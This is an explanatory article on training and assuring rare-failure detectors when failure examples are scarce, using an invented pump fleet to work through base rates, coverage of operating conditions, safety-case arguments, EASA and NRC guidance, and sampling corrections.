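# Training-data coverage for rare-failure detectors when abnormal examples are scarce

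## Rare-failure detectors and the data they learn from

A rare-failure detector is a model that raises an alarm when a monitored system shows signs of a failure that seldom occurs. The system may be a pump, an aircraft engine, a nuclear reactor or, more recently, a language model whose behaviour another program checks. Engineers also call this work fault detection, condition monitoring or anomaly detection. It is difficult because sensors record thousands of hours of the system working as intended but only a handful of failures, or none. Developers therefore train detectors mostly on normal data, meaning records of the system working as intended in any of its legitimate operating states. They have few abnormal examples, meaning records of a failure or of the fault leading up to it.

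### From sensor readings to alarms

A single pressure reading gives little indication of whether a pump is failing, so developers usually start by dividing the readings into fixed-length windows. *Short-Horizon Predictive Maintenance of Industrial Pumps Using Time-Series Features and Machine Learning* (Alghtus, Gannan and colleagues, 2025) studied a centrifugal pump at a petrochemical company in Qatar that logged vibration, temperature, flow, pressure and electrical current once a minute. The study used windows of 60 or 120 minutes, each starting one minute after the last, and reduced each signal in a window to its mean, standard deviation, minimum, maximum and linear trend, giving 25 numbers per window. Neighbouring 60-minute windows share 59 minutes of readings, so a day of data yields over a thousand windows but far fewer independent observations.

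The model then gives each window an anomaly score, which should be higher the further the window departs from normal operation. *Autoencoders for Anomaly Detection are Unreliable* (2025) defines a perfect detector as one that scores every abnormal example higher than every normal one. In practice the two groups' scores overlap, and somebody has to choose the threshold above which a score triggers an alarm.

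In *Continuous Test-time Domain Adaptation for Efficient Fault Detection under Evolving Operating Conditions*, Sun and Fink (2025) train a neural network to reproduce the sensor readings of a healthy system, and compute a score from the gap between the reproduced and real readings. They take the lowest score in a short run of samples, so that a single extreme reading cannot trigger an alarm, and compare it with a multiple of the average gap on healthy data. They choose the multiple by trial, balancing false alarms against sensitivity. *Early Fault Detection on CMAPSS with Unsupervised LSTM Autoencoders* (2026), a study of engine data, similarly requires five consecutive windows above the threshold, about 2% of an engine's record, before raising an alert. A fault visible for only four windows therefore never raises one.

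A detector's miss rate is the share of abnormal cases that raise no alarm, and its false alarm rate is the share of normal cases that do. In one set-up that Alghtus and colleagues tested, the detector missed 12 of the 39 windows that came five minutes before a warning state, a miss rate of 31%. It also flagged 18 of the 119 windows that preceded normal operation, a false alarm rate of 15%.

Those warning states, however, were periods when a sensor rose above the 95th percentile of its own history but stayed below its engineering limit, not failures. With five sensors, this rule can mark up to a quarter of operating time as abnormal, far more than real pump failures would.

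Lowering the threshold reduces misses but adds false alarms, so the right balance depends on how much harm each type of error does. *Evaluating Anomaly Detectors for Simulated Highly Imbalanced Industrial Classification Problems* (2026) notes that in manufacturing, a miss sends a defective product on to the next stage. False alarms cause waste and downtime, and eventually alarm fatigue, in which staff stop trusting the detector.

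### Why abnormal examples are scarce

The first reason is that engineers design equipment not to fail. In *Enhanced Component Performance Study*, a report from Idaho National Laboratory, Ma (2023) used service records from American nuclear plants to count how often normally running motor-driven pumps stopped working. There were 249 such failures between 1998 and 2022, in 88 million hours of running. That is about one failure per 354,000 hours, or forty years of continuous running. In 2020 these pumps ran for 3.5 million hours without one such failure.

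Even 249 failures provide limited training data. The 52 that occurred from 2013 to 2022 were spread over six plant systems, one of which had only a single failure. Ma also worked from failure reports, whereas a detector needs the sensor readings from the hours or days before each failure, which a plant may not have kept.

Maintenance prevents many of the failures that design leaves. *A Survey of Predictive Maintenance Methods* (2025) contrasts running a machine until it breaks, which suits non-critical equipment, with preventive maintenance, in which crews inspect and replace parts on a schedule. Data are therefore poorest where a failure would matter most. According to *Neuro-symbolic AI for Predictive Maintenance (PdM)* (2026), a review, good run-to-failure records are hard to get because operators rarely let equipment fail completely. When a crew replaces a part early, its record ends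 without showing how much longer the part would have lasted.

Breaking machines on purpose is expensive, and each broken machine yields only one example of one fault under one set of conditions. A new design has no history at all. Sun and Fink note that this problem also affects newly installed or refurbished units, whose early records may consist largely of start-up behaviour, so normal data are scarce too.

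A modest number of recorded failures would not be enough either, because failures differ from one another. Ruff, Kauffmann and colleagues (2020) observe in *A Unifying Review of Deep and Shallow Anomaly Detection* that labelled abnormal data often do not exist, and that when they do, they usually fail to cover every way of being abnormal. A model that has learned from ten bearing failures, for example, may be no better at detecting a blocked inlet.

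### Three ways of training

Developers who have no usable failure examples use one-class training, which means training on normal data only. *Robust Fault Detection with One-Class Training* compares four such methods on sensor readings from an operating nuclear plant. Two compress and reconstruct the readings and use the reconstruction error as the anomaly score. The third forecasts the next readings and scores the forecast error, and the fourth measures how far a window of readings lies from the centre of the healthy data.

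All four rest on an idea that Ruff and colleagues formalized. An observation x is abnormal if p(x), its probability density under normal operation, is at or below some small threshold. The definition does not involve failures, so a one-class detector can in principle catch a fault that nobody has seen before. It also counts anything unusual as abnormal, including a legitimate operating state missing from the training data.

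Developers who have a few recorded failures can add them to a large set of normal data and use them to guide what the model learns or to adjust its scores. *Anomaly Detection via Mean Shift Density Enhancement* (2026) describes this approach as more robust than relying on labels throughout, but still sensitive to wrong labels and changes in operating conditions.

Where labelled examples of both normal and abnormal operation are plentiful, the task becomes ordinary classification, in which the model learns a boundary between the two groups. This works well if the abnormal examples resemble future failures. The same paper lists the weak points as too few labels, bias in which failures were labelled, and shifts in what counts as abnormal.

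Papers on anomaly detection use "semi-supervised" inconsistently. *Anomaly Detection via Mean Shift Density Enhancement* uses it to mean training with a limited number of abnormal examples, while *Autoencoders for Anomaly Detection are Unreliable* uses it to mean training with none, which older work called one-class classification. A reader who sees the word in a safety document therefore has to check which data the developers had.

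One-class training does not require examples of failures, but testing still does. Developers can measure a detector's false alarm rate on normal data alone, but they need abnormal examples to measure its miss rate. Because those examples are scarce, the miss rate, which matters most for safety, is usually estimated from the least data.

### Coverage and representativeness

Normal data can fall short in coverage or in representativeness, which are easy to confuse. Coverage is how much of the domain, including its rare conditions, appears in the data. The domain, which engineers call the operational design domain, is the stated set of conditions under which the system is meant to work. Representativeness is how closely the proportions in the data match those met in operation. *Data Representativity for Machine Learning and AI Systems* (Clemmensen and Kjærsgaard, 2022), following a classification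 by the statisticians Kruskal and Mosteller, compares coverage to Noah's Ark, which holds at least one of every relevant kind regardless of how common each is. It compares representativeness to a miniature, like a model train set, in which every group keeps its relative size.

A power plant might run at full power almost all the time. A year of full-power readings may match its usual operation very closely yet contain no start-up. A one-class detector trained on those readings may raise an alarm at a healthy start-up, and it has no examples from which to learn what distinguishes a healthy start-up from a faulty one. A data set split evenly between start-ups and full-power running covers both states, but an overall false alarm rate measured on it would not hold for a normal year.

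Real plant records can resemble the full-power year. *Adversarial Process Disturbances at a Deployable Alarm Budget* (Blakely, 2026) evaluated detectors on sensor data from an operating sodium facility, recorded during normal, steady-state operation.

*From Noise to Knowledge* (2025) reports tests of acoustic detectors on about an hour of recorded operation at a pumped-storage hydropower plant. The only event labelled abnormal was a five-second sound as the plant switched from generating electricity to pumping water. The best detector flagged all 43 samples of that sound, along with 150 samples of routine running. Plant staff expect such sounds during start-ups and mode changes, so under this report's definitions the event was normal operation in a state the plant seldom enters. Detecting it is therefore weak evidence that the detector would catch a fault.

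### A pump with a million windows

The hydropower detector produced more than three false alarms for every alarm its testers counted as true. The ratio becomes much worse when failures are truly rare, as an invented example shows. Suppose an operator has 1,000,000 hourly windows of pump data, equivalent to 114 pumps running for a year. Of these, 100 are abnormal. They come from 5 separate failures of three fault types, which account for 70, 25 and 5 windows. The base rate, the share of operating time or cases that is truly abnormal, is 1 in 10,000. Five failures in a million hours is a realistic order of magnitude, since the rate Ma found for nuclear plants would give about three.

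Now give the operator a detector with a 5% miss rate and a 1% false alarm rate, which would look respectable in most publications.

| | Alarm | No alarm | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abnormal windows | 95 | 5 | 100 |
| Normal windows | 9,999 | 989,901 | 999,900 |

The detector raises 10,094 alarms, of which 95 are real. That is 0.94%. Spread over 114 pumps and a year, it comes to roughly 27 false alarms a day, against a real one about every four days. The general formula is Bayes' theorem. With base rate b, miss rate m and false alarm rate f,

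share of alarms that are real = b(1 − m) / (b(1 − m) + (1 − b)f).

Because b is tiny, the share of alarms that are real depends mostly on the false alarm rate. A detector that missed nothing would raise that share only from 0.94% to 0.99%. For half the alarms to be real, the false alarm rate would have to fall about a hundredfold, to just under 0.01%.

People tend to overlook this when they judge a detector by its error rates alone, a mistake known as the base-rate fallacy. In *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, Axelsson (2000) gives the example of a medical test that is 99% accurate for a disease affecting 1 person in 10,000, the same base rate as the pump's. A person who tests positive has about a 1% chance of being ill. For a small computer network logging a million records a day, 20 of them left by intruders, he calculated that even a detector that caught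 every intrusion would need a false alarm rate of around 1 in 100,000 for two-thirds of its alarms to be genuine. Drawing on studies of plant operators, he judged that most people would stop trusting a device well before half its alarms were false. *Addressing the Pitfalls of Image-Based Structural Health Monitoring* (2024) gives the same warning about systems that look for damage in structures.

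Published test results can hide the problem because test sets often contain a much higher proportion of failures than operation does. *Evaluating Anomaly Detectors for Simulated Highly Imbalanced Industrial Classification Problems* lists public monitoring data sets, and the anomaly rates it gives range from 1% to 30%. The pump detector would look excellent on an enriched sample, one in which abnormal examples are deliberately more frequent than in operation. With 100 abnormal and 100 normal windows, 95 of its 96 alarms would be real. Evaluators have to correct such a figure for the true base rate before applying it to operation.

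Overall accuracy is no better a guide. A detector that never raised an alarm would be right about 99.99% of the pump's windows.

The miss rate can also be misleading. If the detector misses 5% of the 100 abnormal windows, those five could be spread evenly over the failures, or they could be the only five windows of the third fault type. In the second case, the detector would fail to detect one of the three known fault types. The 100 windows also contain much less information than their number suggests, because they record only five events. Since those events cover three fault types, at least one type has occurred exactly once.

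Anyone who wants to rely on this detector needs to answer three questions. First, do the million windows cover the conditions in which the pump has to work, including start-ups and rare loads? Second, are the windows, including the hundred abnormal ones, an unbiased sample, meaning that each case had an equal chance of selection or a known chance that was corrected for? Third, if the operator had found no failures in those million hours, what would that have proved about the pump or the detector?

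## How developers argue that their training data cover the domain

Before putting the pump detector into service, a developer has to persuade someone, usually a regulator or a customer, that the million windows cover the conditions in which the pump has to work. This argument normally forms part of a safety case, which *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (Hodge, Paterson and Habli, 2025) describes as documented evidence joined by a structured chain of arguments. The safety case needs approval before deployment, and the developer has to maintain it for as long as the system is in use.

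The operational design domain (ODD) limits the argument to a written list of conditions. A developer can show that a data set covers that list, but not that it covers every condition a pump might encounter. Hodge and colleagues warn against assuming that the safety guarantees hold outside the list.

The argument usually has six steps:

1. Define the ODD by its parameters and their ranges.
2. Work out from the ODD what data the detector needs.
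3. Show that each region of the ODD holds enough data.
4. Show that the proportions in the data match those in operation.
5. List the gaps.
6. Restrict use, or add safeguards, where gaps remain.

### Defining the domain and the data it needs

The pump's ODD might consist of flow between 50% and 100% of the rated value, inlet water between 5 and 40 °C, and start-ups, shutdowns and restarts after a power cut. The evidence for this list comes from design documents, operating procedures, plant logs and the people who run the pump.

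The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) expects developers to define an operational design domain (ODD) and use it in managing their data. But according to *Ensuring the Trustworthy Development of AI Based Applications* (2025), the agency gives no guidance on what format or method to use. Two teams could therefore write different ODDs for the same pump, and the team that listed fewer operating conditions would find its ODD easier to cover. If that team left out restarts after a power cut, its safety case would not report missing restart data as a gap.

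The developer then turns the list into data requirements, such as 500 hourly windows from each range of flow, taken from at least ten pumps. Hodge and colleagues say the safety argument has to address completeness, robustness, accuracy and balance. They also call for independent testers and separate data sets for training and verification, so that nobody tests the model on examples it has learned from.

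Developers can plan how to collect the data these requirements call for in normal operation, but they cannot record, say, 200 windows of each fault type on demand. Hodge and colleagues point out that some safety-critical data are too expensive or too dangerous to collect. Separating the training and test data makes the shortage worse, because a fault type that has occurred only once can go into just one of the two sets. If it goes into training, nobody can check whether the detector would recognise a second occurrence. If it goes into testing, the result rests on a single event.

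### Filling the regions

Suppose the developer sorts the million pump windows by operating condition and pump state, with each window appearing once. Of the five failures, three were worn bearings, one was a leaking seal and one was a blocked inlet. The counts are invented.

| Operating condition | Healthy | Worn bearing | Leaking seal | Blocked inlet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steady flow, 90–100% of rated | 940,000 | 66 | 25 | 0 |
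| Steady flow, 50–90% of rated | 57,800 | 4 | 0 | 5 |
| Start-up or shutdown | 2,000 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Inlet water above 35 °C | 100 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Restart after a power cut | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Can normal data fill this column? | Yes | No | No | No |

In the healthy column, four of the five cells hold data, and the developer can fill the fifth by staging a few restarts. The counts could still overstate coverage. For example, the 100 windows with hot inlet water could all come from one site in a single warm week, which would make them weak evidence about other sites.

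Eleven of the 15 fault cells are empty. Filling them requires data from real, simulated or deliberately created failures, not more normal data. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission used simulated malfunctions in its pump study.

A finer division makes the imbalance starker. If the developer splits each of six operating parameters into four ranges, the operational design domain (ODD) has 4,096 regions. A million windows would average 244 per region, though in practice most would fall in a few regions. The hundred abnormal windows would leave at least 3,996 regions with no abnormal examples.

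It is harder to determine how much data is enough for one region, a question addressed by MLEAP, a two-year project commissioned by EASA. In *MLEAP Final Report* (2024), Belkacem, Ioualalen and colleagues identified more than fifteen factors that affect whether a data set is complete and representative. They then tested methods for assessing both properties, first on small practice data sets, then on larger ones, and finally on aviation tasks. These were transcribing air traffic control speech, spotting damage on aircraft and helping drones avoid collisions.

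Most of the methods were designed for other purposes, so they gave little direct, measurable information about completeness or representativeness. None could isolate even a subset of the factors, and the tests on speech data produced nothing useful. The team judged that all the methods "remain fuzzy" and need rigorous expert analysis, but it dismissed few outright and concluded that developers should combine several.

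Collision avoidance was also an unusually favourable case because the model has to reproduce a set of lookup tables, which define the whole domain before training begins. No such tables exist for a pump, especially for its faults.

Belkacem and colleagues recommend setting the data requirements from the ODD in advance, then using the trained model to find where the data need adjusting. For a rare-failure detector, the second step works well for false alarms, which appear in quantity on normal data, but badly for misses, because a developer with five recorded failures will see very few of them.

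The developer can compare the training data with a year of plant logs to show that the proportions of operating conditions match. If the pump spends 94% of its time near full flow, about 94% of the training windows should come from that condition. The comparison matters because readily available data may come from a few convenient sites or seasons. In a mock case about an anomaly detector for nuclear plants, regulators, operators and technology developers called for representative data sets and "not merely data availability", according to the Nuclear Energy Agency's summary, *International RegLab Project reports on AI use in nuclear power plant operations*.

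At the pump's base rate, a test set of 10,000 windows in true proportion would contain about one abnormal window, which is too few to measure the miss rate. Developers therefore need a sample enriched with abnormal windows. In a careful safety case, they state which figures came from that sample and which came from data in true proportion.

### Listing the gaps and working around them

Hodge and colleagues use a road-sign detector built for European cars to distinguish three situations that a developer might otherwise treat alike as gaps. A Chinese road sign lies outside the ODD. A rare European sign lies inside the ODD but appears in too few training images. The model may also fail to learn a sign that is in the training images because of how the developers set up the training.

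Thin data and failures to learn have different remedies. A developer can find thin data by counting examples, as in the pump table, but has to test the model to find what it failed to learn. Testing it on a fault requires examples of that fault, so when a fault cell is empty, the developer lacks data and also can't check whether the model learned to detect that fault.

If the training data still have gaps, the developer can narrow the conditions of use. For example, the operator might switch the detector off when the inlet water is above 35 °C, or have an engineer stand by during restarts. Participants in the nuclear mock case similarly proposed tight boundaries to keep an AI application within the conditions it was trained on, as well as independent checks of the data (*OECD NEA project gets ahead of AI use in nuclear industry*, Nuclear News, 2026).

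Such limits work because operators can measure operating conditions and often control them, for example by choosing not to pump hot water. They cannot rule out a fault such as a blocked inlet this way, so for the fault cells they can rely only on safeguards that do not depend on the detector, such as a conventional pressure alarm, a scheduled inspection or a standby pump.

### What aviation guidance and EU law ask for

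EASA set out its expectations in a concept paper on machine learning, whose second issue (March 2024) covers AI that assists people and AI that works in a team with them. The agency names the completeness and representativeness of data as one of the main challenges. It places data management within "learning assurance", an adaptation of the checks that aviation already applies to software development. EASA describes the paper as a first set of usable objectives, not yet definitive or detailed guidance.

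Formal rules are still being developed. In November 2025, EASA opened a consultation on a proposal called NPA 2025-07 (Bailey, 2025, *EASA Opens First Artificial Intelligence Consultation*). It planned a second proposal for 2026 that would apply the general framework to the rules for particular areas of aviation. In a paper for a September 2026 conference, EASA (2026) was still presenting NPA 2025-07, along with a proposed third issue of the concept paper, so developers were working from guidance and proposals at that point.

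EASA describes NPA 2025-07 as a set of detailed specifications for trustworthy AI, written in response to the part of the EU's AI Act that sets requirements for high-risk systems. That part includes Article 10, on data. One duty that EASA quotes from the Act is to examine the data for possible biases likely to affect people's health and safety. A data set with almost no failures could well count as biased in this sense, because the developer cannot tell from it which dangerous faults the detector would miss. However, the duty is to examine the data, and the examination may find that no examples of the failures exist.

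The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI*, which amends the AI Act and the EU's main aviation safety regulation, also gives developers more time to prepare. It entered into force on 27 July 2026 and postponed the duties for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028, according to *The National Law Review* ("EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force", July 2026).

### What nuclear regulators ask for

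Nuclear regulators doubt more openly that data and testing are enough to support a safety case. In *Considerations for Developing Artificial Intelligence Systems in Nuclear Applications* (2024), the Canadian, UK and US regulators write that "no method exists to quantify the failure probability of an AI component" within a system.

Detectors have no failure rate comparable to those the industry is used to having for other equipment, and this is a serious obstacle. An engineer can look up how often a motor-driven pump stops working, which was about once in 354,000 hours in Ma's records, and use that rate in a calculation for the whole plant. A detector's miss rate on a handful of recorded failures can't be used in the same way, because the next failure may be of a different type.

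The three regulators consider it impossible to gain significant assurance about most AI systems from testing alone, because the number of internal states multiplies as a system grows more complex. They focus instead on the design of the surrounding system. Conventional equipment can limit what the AI component can do, and simpler, independent systems can take over when it fails. The paper states principles, and none of the three agencies treats it as a requirement.

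In October 2024 the NRC also published an assessment of how well its regulations and more than 500 regulatory guides cover AI. The NRC describes the framework as generally sufficient, with some areas that need clarification. The assessment found potential gaps in 71 guides, and Nuclear Engineering International lists programmes for initial testing among the affected areas.

In its assessment, the Southwest Research Institute advised the NRC to develop guidance on "systematic testing and documentation to cover rare events". Dennis (2025), in *AI Regulatory Gap Analysis Working Group*, reported that an NRC working group was considering this and five other recommendations. The group preferred new guidance documents to new regulations, and it ranked relying on industry standards, or changing nothing, among the less desirable options. Dennis noted that without guidance, applicants and reviewers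 find it difficult to judge whether an application is complete.

In May 2026, the NRC was still developing a possible framework for evaluating machine-learning condition monitoring of passive components. Iyengar (2026), in *Public Meeting on Digital Condition Monitoring and Maintenance and Diagnostic (M&D) Centers*, also described an approach that matches the depth of scrutiny to the risk, considering the component's importance to safety, what the monitoring does, what would happen if it failed, and how mature the technology is. A detector that only prompts an engineer to take a second look would presumably face an easier review than one that replaces a test.

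### A trial review of a mock application

*What Would Review of an AI Application Look Like?* (Vilim, Munson and Dennis, 2025) describes a mock safety review. A team at Argonne National Laboratory wrote the application and a team at Sandia National Laboratories evaluated it, with NRC staff taking part. The application covered a monitoring system for the equipment that purifies liquid sodium at an Argonne test facility for advanced reactors.

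Argonne's system uses a physics-based model, which the team calibrated with training data, to calculate what the sensors should read. A gap between the calculated and measured values is a symptom of a fault. A second program combines the symptoms with prior probabilities, which are estimates of how likely each fault was before anyone looked at the readings, and ranks the possible faults in components and sensors.

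The Sandia team first checked whether the application was ready for review, using a scale by Steinmetz, Naugle and colleagues (2025) that grades AI systems on five qualities, including performance, robustness and transparency. In the version that Vilim and colleagues show, a system's performance grade rises as its developers move from testing on a broad benchmark to testing on the specific task, and then to testing with the end user. The scale does not include the number of failures in those tests.

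The reviewers' follow-up questions addressed the problem more directly. They asked how the applicants had divided the data for training, tuning and testing, and how the system performed on the test data. They also asked how accuracy varied with each input, and what happened when the applicants removed a faulty sensor. Other questions concerned the detection threshold, the prior probabilities, and how operators would decide that the system needed recalibrating.

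Each of these questions is harder to answer without examples of failures. A developer can set the threshold using normal data alone, for instance by choosing the level that 1% of healthy windows exceed. This fixes the false alarm rate, but the developer still doesn't know how many faults will fall below the threshold and be missed.

The prior probabilities have an even larger effect. With the pump's base rate as the prior, fewer than 1 in 100 alarms were real. If the developer had assumed a prior of 1 in 1,000, an alarm would have had an almost 9% chance of being real. With a prior of 1 in 100,000, the chance would have been about 0.1%. An operator of ordinary pumps can take the prior from decades of service records. A new kind of reactor has no such records, so somebody has to estimate the prior.

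Vilim and colleagues concluded that applicants would benefit from knowing the evaluation criteria in advance, and that reviewers should pay close attention to how a system will work in use. They left for later the important task of deriving the accuracy an AI system needs from its effect on the safety of the whole plant. Until somebody does that, a reviewer can ask for a miss rate but has no principled way to judge whether 5% is low enough. The team expected to publish its full report in early 2026, but the agenda for a March 2026 symposium, posted on the NRC's *Data Science and Artificial Intelligence Regulatory Applications Workshops* page, still lists a review of the draft.

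### Operating conditions and faults

The main weakness of the coverage argument is that an ODD lists operating conditions, while failures are states of the equipment. A bearing can wear out at full flow, at part flow or over a series of start-ups. Collecting more normal data cannot fix this. The pump's developer could stage the missing restarts, fill every cell in the healthy column and truthfully report that the data cover the entire ODD, but 11 of the 15 fault cells would still be empty.

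Full coverage supports a claim about false alarms, such as those raised when a healthy machine starts up. It can also help a detector notice some faults.

At the NRC's May 2026 meeting, the diagnostics company Metroscope described a fault in a steam turbine, where certain drain valves open during start-up and should close afterwards. A model of steady running detected an unexplained loss of 6 megawatts and attributed it to a leaking drain, but could not identify which one. A model that followed the valves through start-ups then identified three that had stayed open. Normal data from a condition the plant seldom enters had therefore helped to find the fault. But this is a vendor's account of one success, and the fault was plainly visible in the valve positions. A fault that barely changes the readings would be much harder to find this way.

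Safety engineers reply that the coverage argument was never meant to stand alone. Hodge and colleagues start from system-level hazards, work out how each machine-learning component could contribute to them, and use this to derive the component's safety requirements. One common technique is failure modes and effects analysis, in which engineers list the ways each part can fail and the effects of each failure.

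Such an analysis improves the pump table by identifying which faults should have columns. Engineers might add a column for cracked shafts, even though none of the 114 pumps has had one. They can also work out which missed faults matter most, since a leaking seal is much more serious on a pump that carries a toxic chemical than on a water pump. But all five cells in the new column would be empty, and the table would still omit any fault that nobody thought of.

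The analysis is more useful for finding out what else would catch a fault if the detector missed it. The three nuclear regulators also take this approach, asking for several independent layers of protection so that safety never depends wholly on one of them. In the safety case, the developer then only has to show that the plant could tolerate a missed fault, such as a cracked shaft, rather than that the detector will catch it.

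The other part of the reply is monitoring during operation. Hodge and colleagues want developers to keep checking that their design assumptions still hold, and to plan in advance how to respond when they don't. Operating conditions can be simple to check. For example, a thermometer is enough to show that the inlet water has passed 35 °C.

Faults are harder to identify because a monitor that reacts to unfamiliar readings may respond the same way to a worn bearing and to a healthy but unfamiliar start-up. A physics-based model like Argonne's can help tell them apart if it holds for the new condition, because it calculates the readings a healthy system should produce under that condition.

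When a detector misses a fault, the operator finds out only from an inspection or a breakdown. Suppose the pump detector misses one failure in 20. If the 114 pumps have five failures a year in total, the first miss would take four years to appear on average, and the operator would need many more years to estimate the miss rate with any precision.

The engineers' reply is convincing as long as the other safeguards are independent of the detector and stay in place, which they won't if the operator treats the detector as a reason to remove them. The three regulators describe such a case, in which a plant uses AI to decide which turbine maintenance it can cut. The cuts could cause more unplanned turbine shutdowns, which would shut down the reactor more often and put unnecessary demands on its safety systems.

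A pump operator who drops a quarterly inspection because the detector has raised no alarms takes the same kind of risk, since a missed fault was tolerable only because the inspection could catch it. Regulators already have to consider replacing scheduled checks with monitoring. Iyengar lists condition monitoring as a possible alternative to quarterly tests of check valves, which let fluid flow in only one direction. As of May 2026, the NRC was still developing the criteria for judging that alternative.

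## What unbiased sampling and coverage mean when failures are rare

The pump's developer has a hundred abnormal windows and cannot quickly get more. Those windows would be more useful if they were an unbiased sample of the pump's failures. But engineers and statisticians use "unbiased" for at least three different properties, and a data set can have one without the others.

### Three meanings of "unbiased"

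Engineers often call a data set unbiased when it is representative, so that its proportions mirror those in operation.

Statisticians usually call an estimate unbiased if it would average out to the true value over many repeated samples. Sampling with equal or known chances makes such estimates possible. This is a weak guarantee on its own, because an unbiased estimate can still be useless. Suppose the true base rate is 0.01% and the operator estimates it from one window drawn at random. The estimate has a 9,999 in 10,000 chance of being 0% and a 1 in 10,000 chance of being 100%, which averages to exactly 0.01%.

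For a rare-failure detector, it matters most that the abnormal examples match future failures in type, severity and speed of development. No sampling method can guarantee this, because nobody can sample failures that haven't happened yet.

| Data set | Mirrors operation? | Estimates right on average? | Mirrors future failures? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 windows from the most convenient pump, matched to the fleet's operating conditions | Yes | No, other pumps may behave differently | No, it may contain no failures |
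| All 100 abnormal windows and 10,000 random normal ones | No, 1% are abnormal instead of 0.01% | Yes, after correction, for the period on record | Unknown |
| Test-bench faults that happen to match the next decade's failures | No | No, nobody knows each case's chance of selection | Yes |

EASA's *MLEAP* project considers a trade-off between representativeness and coverage necessary, because developers have to amplify rare cases before a model can learn them. It also notes that measuring either property objectively requires knowing the true extent and distribution of whatever the data describe. The pump's developer knows these fairly well for operating conditions but hardly at all for faults.

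### What a random sample of the pump data contains

Suppose the developer draws 10,000 of the million windows at random. Each window has a 1% chance of selection, so the sample contains one abnormal window on average. The chance that it contains none is 0.99^100, or about 37%. The rarest fault type, the blocked inlet, accounts for only five windows, so the chance that the sample misses all of them is 0.99^5, or about 95%.

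Sampling whole pumps is riskier. Choosing one pump at random and taking its record for the year yields almost 8,800 windows, and still gives every window in the fleet an equal chance of selection. But if the five failures occurred in five different pumps, there is a 96% chance that the chosen pump had none.

This clustering also reduces what the developer can learn from the hundred abnormal windows. Twenty windows from one failing bearing show the same bearing, under much the same load, with the same damage getting worse. A standard formula gives the equivalent number of independent observations as

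n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ),

where n is the number of windows, m the number per failure, and ρ the correlation between windows from the same failure. With 100 windows, an average of 20 per failure and a correlation of 0.9, the hundred windows are worth about 5.5 independent ones. With perfect correlation they are worth exactly five, one for each failure.

Counting failures instead of windows can make the confidence interval much wider. Suppose the detector catches every abnormal window except the five from the blocked inlet. It has missed 5 of 100 abnormal windows, and the 95% confidence interval for that miss rate runs from 1.6% to 11%. But those five windows are all from one failure, so it has missed 1 of 5 failures, and the interval for that rate runs from 0.5% to 72%. An operator who wants to know whether the detector will catch the next failure needs the interval based on failures.

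More normal data would barely help. Wang, Zhang and Wang (2021), in *Nonuniform Negative Sampling and Log Odds Correction with Rare Events Data*, studied models that estimate the probability of a rare event from a set of readings. They proved that the fitted model's error shrinks with the square root of the number of abnormal examples, however many normal ones there are. Ten times as many abnormal examples would cut the error to about a third, while ten times as many normal ones would leave it almost unchanged. The theorem assumes independent examples, so the effective number of abnormal examples for the pump is much closer to 5 than to 100.

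### Enriching the sample and correcting for it

Since most of the information is in the abnormal examples, developers can keep all of those and discard most of the normal ones. Epidemiologists call this case-control sampling. They recruit people who have a disease (the cases) and a random sample of people who don't (the controls).

King and Zeng (2001), in *Logistic Regression in Rare Events Data*, recommended the method to political scientists who study wars. Their data set had 303,814 observations of pairs of countries, and in 1,042 of them (0.34%) the pair was at war. They calculated that researchers adding new variables to such a collection could save about 99% of their non-fixed costs, and advised that it is seldom worth collecting more than two to five times as many controls as cases. Wang and colleagues likewise found that discarding normal examples loses almost no information as long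 as the remaining ones far outnumber the abnormal ones, but that some is lost when the two numbers become similar.

The pump's developer might therefore train on all 100 abnormal windows and 10,000 random normal ones. About 1% of this enriched sample is abnormal, a hundred times the true base rate, so the model will overstate the probability of failure. King and Zeng explain how to correct this for logistic regression, which calculates the log odds of failure from the readings x:

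ln(p / (1 − p)) = β0 + β1x.

The intercept β0 sets the overall level of risk, and β1 sets how strongly the readings change it. Enrichment shifts only the intercept. If b is the base rate in operation and s is the share of abnormal examples in the sample, then

corrected β0 = β0 − ln[((1 − b) / b) × (s / (1 − s))].

For the pump, (1 − b)/b is 9,999 and s/(1 − s) is 0.01. Their product is almost exactly 100, so the intercept must fall by ln 100, or about 4.6. A window that scored 0.5 before the correction has a real failure probability of about 1%. A window with a real failure probability of 50% would have an uncorrected score of 0.99.

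The developer can also weight the examples during training instead of correcting the intercept. Each abnormal window gets a weight of b/s and each normal one (1 − b)/(1 − s), so a normal window counts a hundred times as much as an abnormal one. According to King and Zeng, weighting works better when the model has the wrong form and the sample is large, while correcting the intercept makes slightly better use of the data.

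Neither method removes another bias that King and Zeng describe, which makes models underestimate the probability of rare events when examples are few. For example, a detector might learn a vibration level that separates failing pumps from healthy ones. A million normal windows are enough to estimate precisely how high healthy vibration can go, but five failures are too few to estimate how mild a failure can be. The mildest failure on record is probably more severe than the mildest that could occur, so the model sets the boundary too high. If severities vary independently, the next failure has a one-in-six chance of being milder than all five on record.

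In a simple case, King and Zeng's approximation for the bias in the intercept is about −1/(2 × number of failures). The estimated odds of failure would be 0.5% too low with 100 independent failures and about 10% too low with five. This bias is small compared with the other uncertainties, but it makes the detector more likely to miss faults. King and Zeng provide a correction.

### Sampling by operating condition

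Developers can oversample rare operating conditions in the same way. In stratified sampling, they draw a chosen number of windows from each condition, then weight the results to match the proportions in operation. Suppose start-ups and shutdowns make up 0.2% of the pump's time but 20% of a test set, and the detector raises false alarms on 40% of those windows and 1% of all others. The raw false alarm rate is 8.8%. To match operation, each start-up or shutdown window should have a weight of 0.002/0.2, or 0.01, and each other window a weight of 0.998/0.8, or about 1.25. The weighted false alarm rate is about 1.1%.

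Importance sampling extends this to conditions that vary continuously. If p(x) is the probability of condition x in operation and q(x) its probability in the test, each result gets the weight p(x)/q(x). The estimated error rate is then

(1/n) × sum of (p(x)/q(x)) × e(x),

where e(x) is 1 for an error and 0 otherwise.

*Why rare failures matter for the assurance of embodied AI*, from the certification company DNV, describes the use of importance sampling in simulations of a car following another car and of a drone holding its height. DNV's engineers first fit an approximate model that predicts where failures are likely. They then draw a share α of the tests from that region and the rest from ordinary operation. This mixture keeps the weight of any single result from exceeding 1/(1 − α), which is 5 when α is 0.8, and so limits the damage from a wrong prediction about where failures lie. In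 both simulations the method gave tighter bounds on the failure probability than random testing.

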